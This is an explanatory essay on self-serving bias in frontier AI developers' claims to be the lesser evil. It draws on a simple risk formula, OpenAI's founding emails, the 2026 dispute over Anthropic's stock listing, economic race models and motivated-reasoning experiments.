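# Self-serving bias in judging one's own organization to be the lesser evil

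## What a lesser-evil judgment claims and where bias can enter

A lesser-evil judgment is the belief that one's own organization should do a dangerous thing because others would otherwise do it, and do it worse. Some of the physicists who pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb believed this about Nazi Germany. Today the best-known believers work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI have long warned that their own products could threaten human existence, and a lesser-evil judgment is a common reason for people who share that fear to build them anyway.

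A lesser-evil judgment may be correct, since companies differ in how careful they are and one of them has to be the most careful. But the people making the judgment usually work for one of the companies being compared, which exposes them to self-serving bias, a systematic tilt in judgment toward conclusions that favor oneself or one's group. Few conclusions favor a company more than the belief that its existence makes the world safer.

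The argument became a public dispute in late 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, attacked the view that safety-minded companies must "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" whatever their rivals do. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but without one he thinks the careful companies should get as far ahead as they can and use their lead for safety research just before the others catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarized the plan as "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate", and pointed out that in a typical conflict both sides are sure they are right.

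### The three premises

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. We are more careful than those who would take our place.
3. Our taking part does more good than the extra racing does harm.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published versions of the first two. He warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI may just hand it to authoritarian powers, and he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on the builders' choices.

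People are often tempted to stop after the opening premise and conclude that an act is acceptable because someone else would do it if they refused. This argument, the replacement excuse, is weak by itself because a reckless company can use it just as well as a careful one.

Whether someone else would build the technology is a question of fact, and clever, sincere people have got it badly wrong. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives two examples. Hitler decided against an atomic program in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago, so the Manhattan Project was not in a race for most of its duration. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. A new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number at four, compared with about forty for the United States.

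Belfield chose these cases to make a point, but also mentions an error in the other direction. American officials thought the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb, but the Soviets tested one four years after the war. Races are therefore not always imaginary, but fear of a rival can't replace the evidence about the rival that the premise needs.

A company also has more options than racing at full speed or giving up. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that halts its capability research, moves those staff to products and to alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), and starts training again if nobody else pauses. A company that compares racing only with giving up will judge racing favorably.

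Even a careful company can add to the harm from racing just by entering the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can skimp on safety to finish sooner. More teams, or more enmity between them, can raise the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes how a firm that cuts safety to improve its odds of winning gives its competitors a reason to do the same. Amodei hopes for the reverse, a "race to the top" in which a careful company that also succeeds commercially makes safety something to compete on.

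### The arithmetic

The premises fit into one line:

net reduction in risk = s × (r_rival − r_own) − a

Here s is the increase in the chance that we, rather than the rival, build the decisive system, whose safety determines the outcome for everyone. The chance of disaster is r_rival if the rival builds it and r_own if we do. The variable a is the extra risk from racing that our participation causes.

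By taking part, the company replaces the rival in a share s of possible futures, and in each of those the chance of disaster changes from r_rival to r_own. The term a counts against this gain, and everyone bears it no matter who wins.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that s = 0.2, r_rival = 0.20, r_own = 0.10 and a = 0.01. The company halves the risk whenever it takes the rival's place, which lowers the overall chance of disaster by 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.02. Racing adds back 0.01, so taking part lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, and the company should go ahead.

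But the company's participation increases overall risk once r_own exceeds 0.15. Suppose its true figure is 16 percent and its staff sincerely believe it is 10 percent. The company is then still safer than its rival, but it makes the world more dangerous by taking part. A six-point error in self-assessment doesn't seem large for a quantity that nobody has ever measured.

More generally, the company has to be safer than its rival by more than a/s, which is five percentage points in the example. The required margin rises quickly as the company's influence falls. At s = 0.05 it is twenty points, so even a company that posed no risk would only break even.

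Some people inside the field put the risk at around 10 or 20 percent. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future. Carlsmith also did the weighing above in words, comparing the good that a frontier developer is well placed to do, such as setting an example in testing for danger, sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation, with Anthropic's marginal contribution to racing and to risky development. Carlsmith concluded that Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, but was "less sure than I'd like to be".

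The formula has no separate term for those good works. A generous reader can subtract them from *a*, which could even push *a* below zero.

### Errors that point the same way

The company's mistakes about these four quantities are probably not independent, because the wish to be doing good influences all four estimates. This makes the mistakes less likely to cancel out.

Bias can enter through r_rival. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there, and quit in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) grants that the company's founding premise was sincere and that its leaders care about the world. But much of the case for pushing ahead rests on distrust of competitors, so staff have an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, especially OpenAI, because thinking better of them would make their own work harder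 to defend. Zarkesh reports not grasping the extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving. (In motivated reasoning, the wish for a conclusion affects which evidence a person looks for and how strictly they test it, usually without their being aware of it.) This is one person's account, and someone who has quit has a motive to believe that quitting was wise. Still, the incentive follows from the argument's reliance on distrust of competitors, so it would exist regardless of who described it.

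The same wish also biases estimates of s and a. People like to think that their work matters, which inflates their estimate of s. The harm from racing is spread over the whole industry, and each company can tell itself that the others would have gone just as fast without it, which lowers its estimate of a. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's a is large because the company pushed the frontier, put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's.

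Estimating r_own poses an extra problem because it may change with the developer's position in the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, to test whether the level of risk, their own risk preferences or their position in the race drove their choices. It found that falling behind drove unsafe choices. A laboratory game is very different from a company with a board and a safety team, but the result suggests that an estimate of r_own made while a developer is comfortably ahead may not hold if it falls behind.

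Small errors add up. The table starts from the invented example and shifts each figure a little in the unflattering direction.

| Quantity | Company's estimate | Less flattering figure | Net reduction in risk if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.005 |
| r_rival | 0.20 | 0.18 | +0.006 |
| r_own | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.006 |
| a | 0.010 | 0.013 | +0.007 |
| All four together | | | −0.004 |

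Correcting only one estimate wouldn't change the verdict, so someone who checked them one at a time would find each slightly optimistic and still approve a plan that raises the risk.

### Bias is not lying

A liar asserts what they do not believe. A marketer picks a statement for its effect on the audience, whether or not it is true or they believe it. Someone who makes an honest error believes something false, but could as easily have erred against their own interest. A biased person is also sincere, but their errors tend to favor their own interest, so a single mistake is weak evidence of bias, and detecting it takes a series of judgments.

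Critics of AI companies often accuse them of lying or marketing. These charges are easier to rebut than a charge of bias, because many people at these companies plainly mean what they say. The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, writes in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that one can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking favorable regulation when they warn about AI, but that their warnings deserve to be taken seriously regardless. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine but still would not let him set the pace of AI. Karpf's argument has the right form for a complaint about bias, because proof that people are sincere doesn't show that they judge themselves accurately.

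Several of the things that can tilt a sincere judgment have names:

- A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person who owes others an impartial judgment gains from one particular answer. It is a fact about the person's position. They can have one and still judge correctly.
- Equity means shares, or rights to shares, in a company, whose value rises and falls with the company's success. For AI company staff it is the most obvious conflict of interest.
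- Bounded ethicality refers to the limits of attention and self-knowledge that lead people to act against their own moral standards without noticing.
- Moral licensing is the proposed effect by which having done something good makes a person freer to do something questionable later. An engineer who spent the spring on safety research might look less hard at a rushed release in the autumn.

### Convenient is not the same as false

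If the staff at each of five AI companies believe theirs is the most careful, at least four of the five groups are wrong. But one may well be right, even if its members reached their belief in the same self-flattering way as the others. Pointing out that the belief suits a group therefore doesn't show whether that group is right.

Bias does affect how much weight their word deserves. Suppose an outsider initially gives each of the five companies a 20 percent chance of being the most careful, and an employee of one of them says, "It's us." If employees would say so 90 percent of the time when it is true and 80 percent of the time when it is false, the outsider should move from 20 percent to about 22. If the same claim came from an unbiased inspector, and inspectors make it 90 percent of the time when it is true but only 20 percent of the time when it is false, the outsider should move to about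 53. (These numbers are invented as well.) So a listener who learns that the speaker is biased should return roughly to their starting estimate, not drop to zero. A critic who treats "they would say that" as a refutation is making a mistake too.

The listener then has to look for other evidence, such as whether people without the interest agree. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, does this for the claim that AI is dangerous, which cynics dismiss as a scheme to lift share prices. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Company leaders also gave these warnings before they had companies. This evidence answers the cynics well, but it doesn't help with the claim that one developer is more careful than another, because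 the survey result is about AI in general and nobody could have judged a company's conduct before the company existed.

Another kind of evidence is a costly signal, an action that is evidence of a trait because most of those who lack the trait would find it too burdensome. Publishing a statement about safety costs a company little. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next big training run, which seems much more expensive.

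### Better than rivals, or good enough

Even if the comparison favors the company and nobody has fooled themselves, the remaining risk can be large. In the invented example, if the rival would certainly have built the system otherwise, the company's participation is a real improvement, but it only lowers the world's total risk of disaster from 20 percent to 19 percent.

Comparative safety means being less dangerous than whoever would take your place, while absolute safety means being safe enough for the work to be acceptable at all. The formula only makes comparisons, so even a very favorable result can't show that a company is safe enough. Carlsmith separates the two questions. He thinks Anthropic is probably better to have than not, but that neither it nor anyone else has a plan for superintelligence that would reduce the risk to what "a prudent and coordinated civilization would accept".

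Alexander and Pace offer different analogies for how much the absolute question should matter to someone who can't stop the others. Alexander, in a reply to Buterin, compares backing the more careful companies to voting for the less bad party, or to supplying Ukraine's army while thinking war is evil. In one comparison from *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that had broken up the cartels' plot would be unlikely to reward the citizens for their own plot.

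Whether to pick a lesser evil depends a lot on whether anyone can stop both sides. No higher authority governs Russia and Ukraine, so it makes sense to pick the better one, whereas Mexico has a government that could stop both sides. With AI, states could in principle halt every developer at once, and Alexander would like them to. The dispute is over what to do while they haven't. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that building something that might kill everyone takes a very good excuse, but concedes that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the remaining hope lies in the fallback plan.

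Developers judge risk both in absolute terms and relative to what others do. Anthropic used to commit to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable absolute level whatever others did. In its February 2026 policy, it argues instead from the risk to the whole ecosystem, though GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists safeguards that the company still promises regardless of its competitors, such as those on chemical and biological weapons. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes that line and replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement, which no company can create by being more careful than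 its competitors.

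## How AI developers have judged themselves against their rivals

Several frontier developers exist because their founders thought they would be a lesser evil than existing developers. OpenAI's is the best-documented case, because a lawsuit between two of its founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, made their early emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails and others that OpenAI itself published in 2024.

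### Each new company distrusted an older one

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI lab at the time, a year earlier. Altman's message contains the first two premises of the lesser-evil argument, but it gives no reason why someone other than Google would be better.

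In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind's chance of building "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That rule is sensible for deciding how hard to work but bad for deciding whether the world needs your company, because the more you overestimate a rival, the more necessary your company looks.

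(DeepMind's founders had worries of their own. When they sold the company to Google, they made an ethics board a condition of the sale.)

On December 11, 2015, the day OpenAI launched, its founders were already sure they had a moral advantage over DeepMind, though OpenAI had no record yet to compare with DeepMind's. They expected DeepMind to try to hire their staff away with huge offers. Altman reported that the team felt great and was saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk told the staff that "we have right on our side and that counts for a lot".

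Openness was a large part of what was supposed to make OpenAI better. Musk's draft of the launch announcement promised to spread AI technology as broadly as possible, so that power would not become too concentrated. Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court record warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's lead scientist, answered that the company should become less open as AI got closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". Greg Brockman, another founder, soon proposed telling *Wired* that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology, so this wasn't a secret plot. But the founders had weakened one of their main reasons for thinking OpenAI was safer than Google, and in the emails they don't reconsider whether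 it still was.

In September 2017, OpenAI's founders turned their suspicion of DeepMind on each other. OpenAI needed far more money, the founders were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, would create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people can do). They said it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their own decisions, and that this was why they hadn't pressed the question of control earlier. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

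Brockman was more confident by January 2018. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", he wrote to Musk, and he proposed keeping it by trying to stay a nonprofit, working harder on safety than other institutions did, and keeping "the other actors honest" by example. He believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. In the same email he said that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body for responsible development, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". He thus treated DeepMind's attempt to lead by example as a tactic, though he saw OpenAI's own as a public service.

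Musk, meanwhile, thought OpenAI was failing. He forwarded an analysis by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, which warned that a lab too weak to compete might make things worse by publishing research that Google could copy for free. Karpathy thought the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla. Musk agreed, but added that even then OpenAI had only a small chance of being a counterweight to Google. In the formula above, Musk was saying that *s* was tiny, so OpenAI would have had to be enormously safer than Google to justify any racing it caused. He concluded that OpenAI needed to grow, preferably inside his own company.

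Three years after Brockman's email, nobody had solved safety, and a group of his colleagues had given up on OpenAI. Seven of them founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part.

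Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. In April of that year, he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he had helped start OpenAI because Google's Larry Page was too relaxed about AI safety. He said OpenAI was now teaching its models to be politically correct, which he saw as teaching them to lie. He proposed instead an AI that seeks the truth about the universe, and argued that it would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe.

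Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, some months after joining its board's failed attempt to remove Altman, and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their launch statement, the founders named no rival, but they promised a company with a single product, a safe superintelligence, whose work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". OpenAI, by contrast, had many products. The founders also promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

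### Which of these claims can be true together

Most of the founders claimed only that they would be more responsible than a particular rival. OpenAI's founders thought they would be better than DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence each thought they would be better than OpenAI. All four judgments could be correct, though they conflict with OpenAI's present opinion of itself. They would conflict with each other only if the founders claimed to be the most responsible, since only one company can be.

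A company also doesn't have to rank first to be right that it is the lesser evil. If the industry had five companies and a clear ranking, the top four could all truthfully say they were better than the fifth.

But a company can't choose which competitors it displaces. When Anthropic wins a customer or hires a researcher, the loser may well be OpenAI or Google DeepMind rather than the most reckless lab in the world. r_rival should therefore be an average over the developers that the company actually displaces. In the invented example, the rival's risk was 20 percent and the company's own was 10 percent. If half of the displaced work would instead have gone to a rival at 12 percent, the average falls to 16 percent, and the net reduction in risk drops from 0.01 to 0.2 × 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.002, so most of the estimated benefit came from assuming that the company displaced only the riskier rival.

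The companies may also mean different things by "responsible", so each could be the best by its own measure. In 2015 OpenAI's founders meant freedom from investors and power spread among many people. Musk now means an AI that tells the truth. Sutskever and his partners mean having no products to rush out, and Anthropic tends to mean testing and safeguards for the most advanced models.

Developers who judge themselves by different measures could all be sincere and correct, but the argument for being the lesser evil depends on only one measure, the chance of disaster. A company that leads on truthfulness still has to show that truthfulness lowers that chance by more than its rivals' precautions do. The measures can also conflict. OpenAI's original safeguard was wide access to the technology, which Musk's anonymous correspondent thought would raise the risk.

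Founders' comparisons also go out of date. Musk's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI betrayed its founding aims as a nonprofit research lab, according to ABC News (*OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). Musk owns a competitor and has an obvious interest in winning. Still, two of the people who vouched for OpenAI in 2015 later founded companies meant to be safer, which suggests that founders are poor judges of how their company will behave once it is large.

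### The dispute over Anthropic's stock market listing

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's claim to be the better company came under attack, largely from people who had once believed it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" on the theory that no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). This reply compares Anthropic with other companies, whereas Coxon had complained that both companies fall short.

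Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion by the end of the day. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to create the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for. By this reasoning, even Anthropic's growth is good for safety, because rivals copy successful companies.

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed, but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that its models are "obviously" better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways. These concessions are stronger evidence than Anthropic's praise of itself because they go against the critic's own argument. But how well a model behaves today is only loosely connected to r_own, which concerns a much more powerful system. CA23 also expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it matters,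 which would leave little time for a plan to slow down at the end and use the lead for safety work.

On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a protest titled *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) yet races to achieve it first. They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

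According to the Center, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*, Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic's defense of the February change is a lesser-evil argument. In a passage of the new policy quoted by Futurism, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The evidence on lobbying is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared a leaked draft bill from the company with an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, and found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't convinced that the draft was better than no bill at all, given how much state law it would have overridden.

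The signatories mostly describe marketing, but Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, alleged bias when he spoke of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

Who signed? About 430 people had by the evening of November 19, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and some of them have interests too:

- Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor, and now runs another company, River AI.
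- Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes the openly downloadable models that compete with Anthropic's closed ones.
- Guillaume Verdon (Extropic) and George Hotz (the tiny corp) sell or develop computing hardware for AI.
- Hendrycks himself became a safety adviser to xAI when it launched in 2023, for a salary of one dollar and no equity.

Heads of campaigning groups also signed, including several from PauseAI, and their organizations attract members and donations by opposing AI companies. These interests don't show that the charges are false, just as an employee's interest doesn't show that the employee is wrong. But they do mean that readers should give little weight to the mere fact that Babuschkin or Wolf thinks poorly of Anthropic.

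Most of the list remains without these names. The mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard, the economist Oliver Hart and the philosopher Jeff McMahan have no obvious stake in a rival developer. Their weakness is that distinction in another field, such as a Fields Medal, gives them no special knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards. It is also hard to find one interest that would unite people who want AI built as fast as possible and people who want it stopped.

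The signatories did not claim that Anthropic is worse than its competitors. Their preamble describes "Anthropic and its rivals" as all racing, and singles Anthropic out for how it portrays itself. Someone could sign and still believe that Anthropic is the least dangerous of them. Mowshowitz holds roughly that combination of views about the company, saying that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

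Others do go further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". That sounds like a flat denial of the company's self-image, but it needn't be. Suppose that Anthropic has a 50 percent chance of building the decisive system, with a 10 percent risk of disaster if it does, and that a sloppier rival has a 20 percent chance of building it, with a 20 percent risk. Anthropic then accounts for five percentage points of the total danger and the rival for four. The more careful company is the likelier culprit because it is ahead. (Whether the world would be safer without it still depends on who would take over its half.)

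On the day of the listing, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, published the essay *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He describes the companies' excuse as the claim that they can't stop the race to build AI but can take part in it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure whether doing it more safely makes it moral to build something that threatens everyone, but he is sure that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

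A person who really regards their work as the lesser of two evils should badly want a third option and say so when given a large audience, and outsiders can check whether they do. Soares cites a September television interview as an example of Amodei failing to do this. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and by Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had really been criticizing Anthropic. The closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

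One evasive answer is weak evidence, and Soares is not a neutral judge of people trying to build superintelligence, since he has spent his career arguing that nobody should. Amodei has also publicly called for companies and governments to coordinate on slowing down, which is an attempt to change the circumstances. Almost anyone would fail Soares's standard of doing "everything in your power". It would be more useful to ask how much Amodei's company has given up to get the slowdown it asks for.

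### Explanations that need no self-deception

The companies' behavior may look suspicious but have an innocent explanation. The simplest is that their leaders have always meant what they say. Alexander argues this against cynics who variously claim that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get rules that lock out competitors.

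In October 2013, when OpenAI did not exist and he had no job in the technology industry, Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In July 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he spoke on a podcast about the danger of an arms race in which companies neglect safety. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs working with an international body might avert the race. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win.

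This history rebuts the cynics' view, and it also offers a little evidence about how the companies compare, since he argued for caution inside OpenAI when it made him unpopular with colleagues. But the solution he proposed in 2017 was for labs to cooperate. His view that a careful company should try to lead the field came later, when he was running one, and Zarkesh reports that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all.

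He may have changed his mind for good reasons, since he had tried cooperation and seen it fail. But a biased person with the same history would have changed his mind too, so we can't tell from his early sincerity whether his own change came from good reasons or bias.

The other explanation is economic: a company may rationally join a race that it thinks is dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. When the same resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has become a bad bet.

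Dziuda offered an explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school. She said that the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm "whether they're in the market or not", so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers, much simpler than the economists' model, shows how this works. Suppose a firm gains 10 if it wins and there is no disaster, every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. A firm with no rivals would expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 from building AGI, so it wouldn't build it. But suppose a rival is building it regardless. Staying out then means an expected loss of 20. Joining gives the firm an even chance of winning but raises the chance of disaster to, say, 22 percent, so the firm expects 0.5 × 0.78 × 10 − 0.22 × 100 = −18.1. That is still a terrible result,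 but it is better than −20, so the firm joins. The rival reasons in the same way, and both end up far worse off than if neither had built anything.

This explains a lot of apparent hypocrisy. A firm in this position can honestly call the race a disaster, ask the government to restrain everyone, and keep racing until the government acts. Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support regulation because shared limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

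How far the logic of the race excuses a firm depends on the assumptions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a larger catastrophe makes firms rush to deploy under a wider range of conditions. In the example above, however, if the loss from disaster is 1,000 instead of 100, joining yields about −216 and staying out −200, so the firm stays out. It would still join if its entry added nothing to the risk, because the expected loss would then be the same either way and only the prize would matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes another model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which high risk rules out perpetual racing, though firms find it harder to hold back when they can hide their capabilities from each other. A developer who says that the race left no choice is therefore relying on a low estimate of *a*, the harm its own participation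 does.

The Chicago model also conflicts with Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. In the model, competitors slow down when a firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, whereas Anthropic's policy assumes that they would carry on and set the pace. How rivals would respond probably depends on whether they believe the promise and fear the disaster themselves.

A larger gap in the economic account is that it doesn't explain what people at these companies believe. The two firms in the example are equally careful, and each joins for the prize, without needing to think it is safer than the other. The race can therefore explain why a company like Anthropic or OpenAI keeps building, but not why its staff are convinced that the world is better off with them doing it. A company that would have raced anyway has good reason to welcome that conviction.

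## How people reason their way to a favorable view of themselves

People can't simply decide to believe that their company is more careful than its competitors, even if they want to. Staff at Anthropic or OpenAI who believe this can usually give detailed reasons. If their wishes distort the comparison, the distortion must be somewhere in those reasons.

### Can I believe it, or must I?

Kunda (1990) explained in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They search their memory for beliefs that would support it, combine them into an argument that might persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if the argument seems good enough. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall more past successes than failures, then form a theory of why people with a personality like theirs tend to succeed. The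 student doesn't notice that they searched only part of what they know, or that a different wish would have led them to evidence for the opposite conclusion. Psychologists call this an "illusion of objectivity".

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described people as asking "Can I believe this?" about a claim they welcome and "Must I believe this?" about one they don't. They can usually accept the first claim, because some evidence supports almost anything, and reject the second, because almost any evidence has a flaw.

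Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this double standard in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes one of their experiments, in which people put saliva on a test strip to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some that the strip would change color if they were healthy, and others that it would change color if they were ill. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, so the first group got bad news and the second got good news. People who got bad news waited longer before accepting it and were more likely to test themselves again. In another experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information. People who liked the student kept turning cards in the hope of finding something nice to say, while those who disliked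 him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day", as quoted by Decision Science News.

People can apply the double standard in good faith, because each extra check can be good practice. In an invented example, a safety test mistakenly clears a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. A company accepts any pass but repeats the test after a failure, up to three runs in total, because failures sometimes come from a faulty setup. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model gets through with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The engineers could defend every rerun to an auditor, but their mistake is to rerun only failures. When a competitor's model fails a test, they have little reason to wonder whether the competitor's setup was faulty.

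Kunda also stressed that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, and they often have to accept conclusions they dislike. Staff can't easily persuade themselves that their company published a safety report if it didn't. They have far more room to believe what they want about r_own and r_rival, because these concern systems that don't exist yet.

Wanting to be right can make people reason more carefully. In studies that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought harder and relied less on first impressions, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. The people in those studies had no preferred answer, so the results don't show what happens when someone wants to be accurate and also wants their employer to compare favorably.

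### The same file, two predictions

The best evidence that merely having a side biases judgment comes from mock lawsuits run by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein with several colleagues. A motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Nobody saw the impact, the driver had been drinking earlier that day, and the motorcyclist may have been careless too. The experimenters randomly assigned students to be plaintiffs or defendants and gave both sides the same 27 pages from a real Texas case. Each student predicted what a judge who had read the same file would award, and close guesses earned a reward. The students then negotiated in pairs for half an hour, paying legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to agree, the judge's figure of $30,560 became the settlement.

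Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that in the first version, from 1993, the plaintiffs' average prediction was $14,527 higher than the defendants'. The gap was even larger, at $17,709, when the two sides judged what a fair settlement would be, although they were asked to answer as a neutral third party would.

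These disagreements were larger in pairs that failed to settle. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, found that predictions differed by $41,800 on average in those pairs, compared with $6,562 in pairs that settled. This doesn't prove that the bias caused the failures, since a stubborn person might both predict greedily and bargain badly. An earlier experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, addressed this problem by varying when pairs learned their roles. Of the pairs that learned their roles before reading the file, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those that learned them only after reading it and making their predictions. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains the hypothesis behind the design, which is that it is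 easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made.

Few people at AI companies get to review the evidence before they take a side. They probably learn most of what they know about their rivals' safety work afterward, often from colleagues on the same side.

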